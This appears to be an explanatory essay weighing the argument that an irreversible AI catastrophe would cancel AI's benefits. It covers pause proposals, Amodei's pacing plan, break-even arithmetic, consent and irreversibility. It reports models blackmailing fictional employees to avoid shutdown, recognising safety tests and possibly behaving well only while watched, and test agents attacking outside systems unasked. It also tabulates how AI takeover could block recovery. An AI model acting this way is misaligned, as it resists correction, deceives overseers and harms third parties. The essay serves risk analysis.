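# The Argument That an Irreversible AI Catastrophe Would Cancel AI's Benefits, and the Replies to It

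## Background: the promised benefits and the proposals to wait

The argument that an irreversible catastrophe would cancel AI's benefits is part of a wider dispute over whether companies should keep building more powerful AI, and how fast. The companies point to the benefits they expect, above all cures for disease and rapid economic growth. People who want them to wait reply that a delay would only postpone those benefits, whereas an irreversible catastrophe would leave no one to enjoy them. Most of the disagreement is about how likely such a catastrophe is and how much a delay would help prevent it.

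The catastrophe in this argument usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A catastrophe is irrecoverable if no later effort can restore what people lost, as with human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Writers in the field more often speak of existential risk, the risk of an outcome that ends humanity or permanently and drastically cuts its potential.

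Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, laid out the hopes and fears about AI in four essays between October 2024 and November 2026. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) defines his term "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of copies working together would probably amount to superintelligence, though a single copy may fall a little short of it.

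### Why humans might lose control

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust its internal numbers until it does well on an enormous range of tasks, a process Amodei compares to growing something rather than building it. More resources and influence help with nearly every goal a model might be trained on, such as writing apps, proving theorems or designing drugs. The classic worry is that training may therefore leave the model with a general tendency to gain power, or with a way of reasoning that leads to power from almost any task. The model would then carry that tendency into the real world, where humans hold the power.

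Amodei recounts this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and rejects its strongest form. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague story about incentives for proof. The models his company studies absorb many different humanlike motives and personas from the human writing in their training data, rather than pursuing one narrow goal with perfect consistency. He accepts a milder version that he thinks is more robust, in which models develop odd behaviour for many reasons, some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some fraction of it will be destructive. Once the models are also very capable, the danger is clear even without a specific story of how it happens.

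Amodei cites laboratory evidence for the odd behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, the model sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other leading developers often did the same. Testing before release is only partly reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety evaluations as tests, and a badly motivated model could behave well just while it is being tested. Amodei also does not trust a balance of power among many AI systems, because developers share training methods, which could fail everywhere at once. The worry has since extended beyond the laboratory, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

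Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, hold roughly the view that Amodei rejects. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Most researchers are less certain. The campaign group PauseAI cites estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome in its *FAQ*. AI researchers in general gave a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%, while AI safety researchers gave an average of 30%, with answers from 2% to 97%. PauseAI warns that selection probably skews both groups, in opposite directions.

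### The case for building

Amodei is optimistic about medicine because he thinks a shortage of cleverness often holds biology back. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools for measuring or altering living systems, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. If a vast supply of expert researchers raised the rate of such discoveries tenfold, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress could arrive in five to ten. He does not estimate a larger increase because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

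The results Amodei lists include prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He concedes that he has no rigorous method behind the list and expects to be wrong on details. In 2024 he measured his timeline from the arrival of powerful AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he wrote simply of cures for most major diseases within the next five to ten years. He has a personal stake in the speed because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

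Medical progress may be slower than Amodei expects. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* (August 2026) contrasts cancer with the field's great success, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold learned from decades of clean, standardised data. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, the data on it are messy or missing, and a trial that checks whether patients stay in remission for five years takes five years. No drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market by August 2026, and Amodei conceded that month that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. These obstacles affect when the benefits would arrive more than how large they would be, so even a much slower schedule would leave a great deal to lose.

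He is less confident about growth. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He reckons this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. Ten years of 20% growth would multiply income about sixfold, to roughly $12,400, which is near China's level, but five years would raise it to only about $5,000.

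Amodei's remaining reason is about who gets powerful AI first. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he expects it to improve two of a dictator's main tools, propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying rivals advanced chips, and then to share the benefits widely with countries that support it. This reason holds even if the cures come slowly. Unlike the others, it gives a country grounds to build AI even if that country would prefer that nobody built it.

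### Proposals to halt

In this debate, a pause is a temporary or open-ended halt to the development of more powerful general AI systems. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the letter did not lead to a pause.

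PauseAI, a network of volunteers around a small nonprofit, wants a halt with no time limit. In its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) kept the GPT-4 threshold, which developers have long since passed, and asked for a halt until they know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would apply to the largest general-purpose models, leaving almost all existing AI and most future AI legal. Individual countries, above all the United States, could start alone, but PauseAI doubts that any country or company would hold back for long while its rivals carried on, so it wants a treaty that includes China.

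How long the benefits would have to wait depends on the condition for restarting, which PauseAI words in different ways. One version is that people must know how to build AI safely, which is already demanding. Elsewhere the group asks for "provably safe" AI, a far higher standard, and nobody can say when or whether researchers will meet it. PauseAI acknowledges in *Mitigating pause failures* that an endless pause would forfeit AI's benefits and leave humanity exposed to other dangers that AI might have helped with. It proposes stating the restart condition in advance, but that helps only if someone can eventually satisfy the condition.

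Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents their institute's outline of one, in which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher draws on the history of arms control and admits that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous AI work from harmless work. In practice the ban and PauseAI's treaty look much alike. The larger difference is in the estimated odds of extinction behind them. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance has to weigh it against the cures AI might bring, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with present methods would never deliver those cures.

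The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), is less detailed and has drawn far more supporters. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 the Statement had more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

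PauseAI would block the next generation of general models, whether or not they amount to superintelligence, whereas the Statement's signatories object only to superintelligence itself. Many of them want AI tools for medicine and energy in the meantime, so their proposal would give up fewer benefits during the wait. The Statement does not specify which training runs count as developing superintelligence, and any law based on it would have to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the signatories, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He means that it is a safety requirement. That is a fair description, but a requirement that no developer can yet meet has the same effect as a ban until one can.

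### Amodei's pacing

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would keep going. He allowed only for a slight moderation of the pace, which export controls on chips might make possible.

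By September he was writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models without halting development, which he calls pacing. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the July incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. His plan includes outside evaluators working inside the companies with employee-like access, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because he doubts that researchers could have made use of the extra time with the weak models of that day.

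Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, turns the plan into principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Yet Amodei's essay describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.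 His opposition to a pause therefore depends on a judgment about risk that advocates of a pause dispute.

Amodei defends it by arguing that the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, complains that Amodei asserts this good outcome more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make matters worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but he finds no reason given to think that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. The complaint fits the November essay better than Amodei's work as a whole, since the January essay describes specific methods, such as training models on a written set of values and examining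 their internal workings. Those methods give grounds for expecting the risk to fall, but they do not show that it will become "very small".

The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed the September plan, though others object to pacing because they distrust its proponents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is right about the commercial race, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry should not police itself. This is a reason to want governments to set the pace, but it does not weaken the case for slowing down.

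The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that the measures are too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, even with generous assumptions, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume building only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei disagree because Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects that making it very small will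 take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow.

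## The argument set out premise by premise

The shortest version of the argument is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "rushing ahead destroys those benefits". He spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, and he would still think it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He thinks "now or never" is a false dichotomy because people can either race ahead and die or take the time to do the job properly.

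That answer is enough for someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky. If the risk is only 5% or 10%, rushing ahead will probably deliver the benefits, and the case for waiting needs more steps. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Some of the outcomes that advanced AI could bring about are irrecoverable.
2. In those outcomes nobody enjoys AI's benefits.
3. A delay postpones the benefits without destroying them.
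4. A delay makes an irrecoverable outcome less likely.
5. Waiting brings no comparable danger of its own.

The conclusion is that people who want AI's benefits should prefer to wait for them. The argument is appealing partly because it starts from the developers' own goal, so someone could share all of Amodei's hopes for medicine and still reach this conclusion.

Irrecoverability matters because a recoverable disaster would only postpone the benefits, perhaps for less time than a long pause would. It is nearly a truism that nobody enjoys the benefits after extinction. This is less obvious for a permanent loss of human control, since people might survive that and still receive some of the medical benefits. Whether delay lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time, because a pause without safety work would help very little.

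Some advocates of waiting qualify the last premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty that takes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as its starting point, acknowledges that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and open some routes to authoritarian rule. It argues that racing towards superintelligence would be more dangerous still. This is easier to believe than the stronger claim that waiting is safe.

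### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that a catastrophe would cancel AI's benefits can mean two things. On the weak reading, the benefits are worth nothing if the catastrophe happens. On the strong reading, no benefit, however large, can justify any risk of such a catastrophe. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes a view close to the strong reading, held by people who think it wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation.

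The weak reading is hard to deny, at least for extinction, but it does not imply the strong one. It means only that the benefits are worth nothing if the catastrophe happens. At a 10% risk, there is still a 90% chance of enjoying everything the developers promise. Patients who die on the operating table get none of the benefits of surgery either, but people still agree to operations. A similar claim holds for every gamble that could be fatal, so the weak reading cannot by itself rule any of them out.

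A case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) seems at first to support the strong reading. A taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, and argues that Altman has even more reason for restraint because he is risking eight billion lives.

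The refusal is easy to explain without the strong reading, because waiting for the bridge takes five minutes and removes the danger. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack, the passengers might reasonably hesitate to refuse. The larger number of people in the AI case does not settle the comparison either, because the benefits also grow with the number of people. Each person risks their life in both cases, but the taxi passenger gains five minutes, while someone who lives to see a cure for cancer or dementia may gain decades. Häggström's argument is stronger when he considers the release of a single model, which would bring only a small part of those gains.

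The strong reading would also forbid crossing the street, which nobody accepts. Häggström points out that whenever he crosses one, there is some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰ but crosses anyway, and he would not have minded if GPT-5 had carried a risk that small. A risk of one in a million troubles him more, since it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Even then, he does not say that the arithmetic alone forbids taking the risk, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes.

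Häggström therefore accepts that there is some limit on acceptable risk, and the dispute is over where it lies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's limit their "Faust parameter" and has put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also warns that any limit has to cover the whole course of development, including models from rival companies, rather than one release at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

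### The break-even rule

If some risk is acceptable, the question becomes how much benefit to give up by delaying for a given gain in safety. Let B be the value of AI's benefits if developers build superintelligence now and it goes well. Let p be the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe if they build it now, and q the risk if they wait. Let d be the share of the benefit that survives the delay. If nothing is lost by waiting, d is 1. If a tenth is lost, for instance because some people die before cures arrive, d is 0.9.

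On the weak reading, the benefits count for nothing after a catastrophe. Building now is therefore worth (1 − p) × B on average, and waiting is worth (1 − q) × d × B. Both sides contain B, so it drops out, and waiting is better when

d × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

Suppose a delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Waiting is then better if 0.95 × d is more than 0.9, where d is the fraction of the benefit that remains after the delay. This means d must be above about 0.947, so the delay is worth it if it reduces the benefit by less than about 5.3%.

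The size of the benefit cancels out because it raises the stakes on both sides in the same proportion. Doubling the estimate of what AI will bring doubles both the loss from postponing it and the loss from a catastrophe. Neither developers nor their opponents can therefore win the argument just by pointing to how large the benefits would be. The kind of benefit does matter, because it affects d. A cure that arrives a year late does nothing for a patient who has six months to live, whereas people born next century would lose very little from the delay.

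The table gives the result when a delay halves the risk, starting from different levels.

| Risk now | Risk after the delay | Share of the benefit that must survive | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.947 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.889 | 11.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.667 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 45% | 0.182 | 81.8% |

Halving the risk of catastrophe justifies a much longer delay when the risk is large than when it is small, which largely explains why the two sides fail to engage with each other's arguments. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, who might put the risk at 99% now and 90% after decades of work, waiting would be worthwhile even if it meant losing almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Someone who starts at 2% could never justify a delay that lost more than 2% of the benefit, even if it removed the risk completely.

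The same formula gives the break-even point, the reduction in risk that exactly offsets the benefit lost to a given delay. It is (1 − p) × (1 − d) / d. Starting from a 10% risk, a delay that loses 1% of the benefit breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.9 percentage points, and one that loses 5% breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 4.7.

Dangers during the wait enter the rule in the same way. If another irrecoverable catastrophe has a chance b of happening before superintelligence arrives, the left-hand side of the rule is multiplied by (1 − b). In the example where the risk falls from 10% to 5%, a value of b above about 5.3% would make waiting worse even if the delay had no other downside.

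### Counting the world that already exists

So far the rule counts only the benefits of AI, but extinction would also end the lives that people would have led without superintelligence. Let W be the value of those lives. Building now is then worth (1 − p) × (W + B), and waiting is worth (1 − q) × (W + d × B).

Counting W, the value of the ordinary future, strengthens the case for waiting, because people go on living their ordinary lives during a delay and are more likely to keep them afterwards. Suppose AI's benefits, B, are worth as much as W, and waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. Counting W then lowers the share of B that must survive the delay from 0.947 to 0.895. If W were more than 18 times B, the same cut in risk would make waiting right even if it lost AI's benefits entirely.

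The size of the benefit matters again once W is in the sum. Larger benefits make the ordinary future less important by comparison and push the required share back up towards 0.947, but never above it. An advocate of speed who believes that superintelligence would make life a million times better is back at the simple rule, and still has to show that waiting would lose more than about 5.3% of the gain.

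### Now, later or never

If the alternative to building now is never building at all, rather than building later, then building now is better whenever p is less than B / (W + B). If superintelligence would make the future ten times as good as the ordinary one, B is nine times W, and building now is better at any risk below 90%. A case for speed therefore looks far stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. Bostrom, for example, models the choice between now and never before the choice between now and later.

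Suppose again that B is nine times W, and that a delay lowers the risk from 10% to 5% and preserves 96% of the benefit. In units of W, never building is worth 1, building now is worth 9 and building later is worth about 9.16. Someone who compared only now and never would conclude that building now is obviously right, although waiting is slightly better. Yudkowsky has this mistake in mind when he calls "now or never" a false dichotomy.

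A delay can still become permanent, however. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. It cites earlier moratoriums as evidence. Scientists soon lifted the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, and bans on human cloning have stayed in place. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out.

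Two features of AI could make a pause especially hard to end. If restarting requires proof of safety, the essay's author doubts that anyone could provide it within decades. Computing power would also keep accumulating during the pause, so ending it might cause a sudden jump in capabilities, which governments could see as a reason to extend the pause.

In the example above, a chance of about 2% that the delay becomes permanent is enough to make building now the better choice, because waiting was only slightly better and a permanent ban would lose nearly all of a very large benefit. If the delay lowered the risk from 50% to 25% instead, waiting would still be better with a chance of permanence as high as about 35%. The essay's estimate cannot be used directly in this calculation, because a restriction with no end date may still end after 15 years. The essay also argues that a ban lasting more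 than a few decades would probably need something like a global police state to enforce it, which suggests that a permanent ban is unlikely.

"Now or never" is still a false choice, but "now or later" is accurate only if the pause can realistically end. Yudkowsky and Soares are vague about how it would end. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration while apparently wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually. If the risk is as high as they estimate, this hardly affects the result, but it matters much more to someone who is waiting to bring a 10% risk down to 5%.

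### Consent

The calculations so far leave out who decides. Häggström's taxi driver at least asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking. Yudkowsky similarly objects that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked sick people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families.

The need for consent might save the strong reading, because a large benefit does not usually permit one person to gamble with another's life. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out, so no harm is done. Even so, the act seems to violate the stranger's rights. No amount of pleasure for the player or onlookers could justify it, and a bystander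 could rightly use force to stop it. If people have a right not to be put at risk in this way, that right still holds when the expected benefits exceed the expected harms.

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk argues that if a risk were acceptable only when everyone exposed to it agreed, any resident of a town could veto anyone else's driving there, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Häggström concedes that if everyone affected by a large engineering project had a veto, the technological progress that has made people richer would stop.

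An obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, but this fails to rule out some wrongful small risks. In one version of Russian roulette, the player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in a single chamber. The victim's risk is one in 600,000, which is below a threshold of, say, one in 500,000, but the game is still plainly wrong. A threshold for each individual also deals poorly with pollution that exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, because it is more likely than not that somebody will be harmed.

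These puzzles concern small risks, and they matter less for superintelligence. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, it is far above any threshold set to permit driving and making toast. Each person also bears the full risk, because extinction kills everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion can still compare building AI to making toast, but they would first have to defend that figure.

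A more serious reply draws on the philosopher David McCarthy's view, as Smith describes it, that any imposition of risk infringes a right but sufficiently strong reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, a person who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine without asking if there is no other way to survive. The encyclopedia entry suggests a further condition, that risks are acceptable as part of a fair exchange. I may expose you to the danger of my driving because you may expose me to yours, and we both gain from living in a society with cars.

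Advocates of building AI could say that superintelligence fits this pattern, since everyone runs the risk and everyone stands to gain, unlike the sleeping victim of roulette. The exchange is fair only if the gains reach everyone, which so far has only been promised. Even if they did, a healthy 20-year-old would be risking about 60 years of ordinary life at the same odds as an 85-year-old who has much less to lose and needs the cures more urgently. The two might reasonably want different things, and averaging over them doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

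Häggström proposes replacing individual consent with democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he notes that no such elections exist at present. He later set the threshold at a solid majority of the world's population in *Full speed ahead!*, which also criticised Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He also doubts that people's wishes follow life-expectancy calculations. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. That is a guess, and an older or sicker group might answer differently.

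A majority vote is a reasonable demand, but it gives up the strong reading. If most people may decide to accept a 10% risk for the sake of cures, then a benefit can justify the risk, provided the right people decide. A vote also exposes the minority to the risk without their agreement. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that an arrangement should not be called "informed consent" if individuals cannot opt out.

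The demand for consent also applies to a worldwide ban. A ban would stop patients and developers who wanted to take the gamble, and some of those patients would die while it lasted. Häggström could answer that failing to create a cure is not as bad as killing someone, and most people would agree. But governments that enforce a ban also prevent others from trying to create a cure, so they too would need a mandate. A weaker one might be enough, since voters can reverse a ban but not an extinction.

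Decision-makers have taken a risk of this sort before without asking the public. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, which physicists on the Manhattan Project had feared might ignite the atmosphere. They judged this very unlikely, and they were right, but their written report, dated the year after the test, still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Wartime secrecy made a vote on the test impossible. AI companies do not have that excuse, since their leaders discuss the danger in public, and Häggström thinks they must show that the risk is small before they release a model. He cites polls that suggest a majority in the West would support slowing down, but poll answers fall well short of the informed decision he asks for, which would require voters to weigh the size of the risk against the cost of waiting.

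## What makes a catastrophe irreversible

In the break-even rule, p is the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so the result depends on which outcomes someone counts in p. Extinction counts, but a cyberattack that wiped out a year of global economic growth does not, because people would rebuild. Most of the outcomes that worry people fall between these two, and classifying them requires a stricter definition of "irreversible" than the everyday one.

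As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Irreversibility* (2010), any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Nobody could undo an extinction or bring back a patient who died the year before a cure arrived. If irreversibility in this sense were enough to rule out a choice, it would rule out both building AI and waiting.

Sunstein offers two narrower meanings. One concerns option value, the extra value of a choice that people can revise once they know more. The other concerns the loss of something distinctive or even unique. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that a loss may be irreparable even when people can do something about it, but not enough.

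In the argument about AI, a catastrophe is irreversible if nothing anyone could do, then or later, would restore humanity's ability to survive and steer its own future. Irreversibility differs from severity, which is how badly a disaster affects each person, and from scale, which is how many people it affects. A single death is severe and irreversible but small in scale. The Second World War killed tens of millions, yet the countries it wrecked rebuilt. Irreversibility also differs from irreplaceability. The theft of a manuscript's only copy can be reversed if the police recover it, even though the manuscript is irreplaceable, while burning a banknote is irreversible even though any other banknote of the same value would do just as well.

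Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes separate principles for irreversible and for catastrophic harm. When regulators face an irreversible harm and know little about its size or likelihood, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. When they face a catastrophic harm, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Both principles could apply to an uncontrolled superintelligence. But the loss can be too large to justify keeping the option, so neither principle settles how long a pause in AI development should last, and Sunstein himself criticizes precaution that ignores the dangers it creates.

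### Why survivors matter

The usual definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He calls lesser global disasters endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. He does not mean that such disasters would be acceptable, and they could be the end for the people persecuted in them.

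Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that illustrates how much can depend on recovery. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater.

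A war that killed 99% of today's population of about eight billion would kill 7.92 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants, and Parfit expects the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on it sustainably for that time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are possible, more than a million times the number of people alive now.

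Parfit's conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors would recover, since if they died out over a few centuries, nearly as much would be lost as if everyone had died at once. The second is an impersonal view, on which people who might exist in the future also count. People who hold a person-affecting view judge a choice by its effects on people who already exist, so they think the first step is worse, because it kills 99 times as many people as the second. They have less reason to put extinction in a separate category, but they can still accept the weak reading, because people killed in a catastrophe can't benefit from cures.

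### Risks taken again and again

Irreversibility also changes how risks add up. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use "ruin" to mean a loss from which nobody can recover. A gambler can keep playing after losing half a fortune, but not after losing all of it. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it stops there, however good its prospects were.

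If someone repeatedly takes an independent risk of ruin p, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% risk, that chance falls below 50% after 69 rounds and is about 37% after 100. Lowering the risk to one in 10,000 only delays the problem, since the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is again about 37%.

A favourable average can hide the risk of ruin. If a gambler repeatedly stakes a whole fortune on a bet that pays 2% but has a 1% chance of losing everything, the expected return is just under 1% per round, yet the chance of having nothing left after 100 rounds is about 63%. Häggström's warning about a long series of releases rests on the same arithmetic.

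The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and never shrink, and neither assumption is safe for AI. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a whole way of building AI is flawed, and any flaw would prove fatal at the first release. Then surviving the first release means surviving all 100, and the chance of that is 99%. The risks for AI are probably partly independent, because each more capable model is partly a new test. The risk may also fall as developers learn. If it starts at 1% and halves with every release, the chance of surviving an endless series of releases is about 98%. Continuing indefinitely at the same level of risk, however, would make catastrophe almost certain.

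Taleb and colleagues go much further. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it is permanent, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any possible benefit. This would support the strong reading of the argument about AI, but treating the harm as infinite is doubtful. Extinction is permanent, but the future it takes away would have ended eventually anyway. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives is enormous but finite. He also points out that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, so an infinite harm would weigh against every available choice, including waiting.

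"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" makes a useful distinction between local and spreading harm. It accepts nuclear power in small amounts because even a very bad accident would stay local, but it calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants until nobody can separate the two. AI models can copy themselves across networks, so in this respect they resemble the crops more than the reactors. Harm that spreads isn't always permanent, though. Smallpox reached most of the world before a vaccination campaign eradicated it.

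### Which outcomes leave a way back

The probability accounting in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves permanent. Put in words, the total risk is

(chance of catastrophe × chance that it proves permanent) + chance of a permanent loss without that catastrophe.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, 40% of such catastrophes would be permanent, and there is a further 2% chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe. The existential risk is then 4% plus 2%, or 6%, and only that 6% belongs in p. Recoverable catastrophes reduce the value of building now but don't cancel it. Estimates of the chance of a "very bad outcome", like those PauseAI cites, may well include both permanent and recoverable losses.

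A society that has not recovered after 50 years might recover after 80, so waiting cannot prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why the realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable. The table applies this test to five outcomes. The last, gradual disempowerment, is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that people now do.

| Outcome | Who might bring about a recovery | What would have to stop them |
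|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Nothing |
| Collapse with survivors | The survivors and their descendants | A missing resource, or a cause of collapse that persists |
| Locked-in dictatorship | Subjects, rivals, defectors | Enforcement that needs no human cooperation |
| AI takeover | People who still control electricity, chips or weapons | AI systems that supply and defend themselves |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers, voters, consumers | An economy and a state that no longer need them |

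Extinction is the one clear case of an irreversible catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the time the Earth has left, especially if the great apes died out as well. A new species might also care about nothing that people value.

People most often misjudge a collapse with survivors, because it would look like the end of the world even if it were reversible. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild, even after a complete collapse. Anyone who disagrees would need to identify a specific obstacle, such as the loss of some critical resource, or a discovery that can't be erased and lets tiny groups bring down civilisation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists a nuclear winter that ruins agriculture for a long time as an existential catastrophe, but by this test it would be one only if the survivors could never restore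 farming and much else. A collapse caused by hostile AI could be worse than one caused by war, because the AI might still be there afterwards, whereas the war would have ended.

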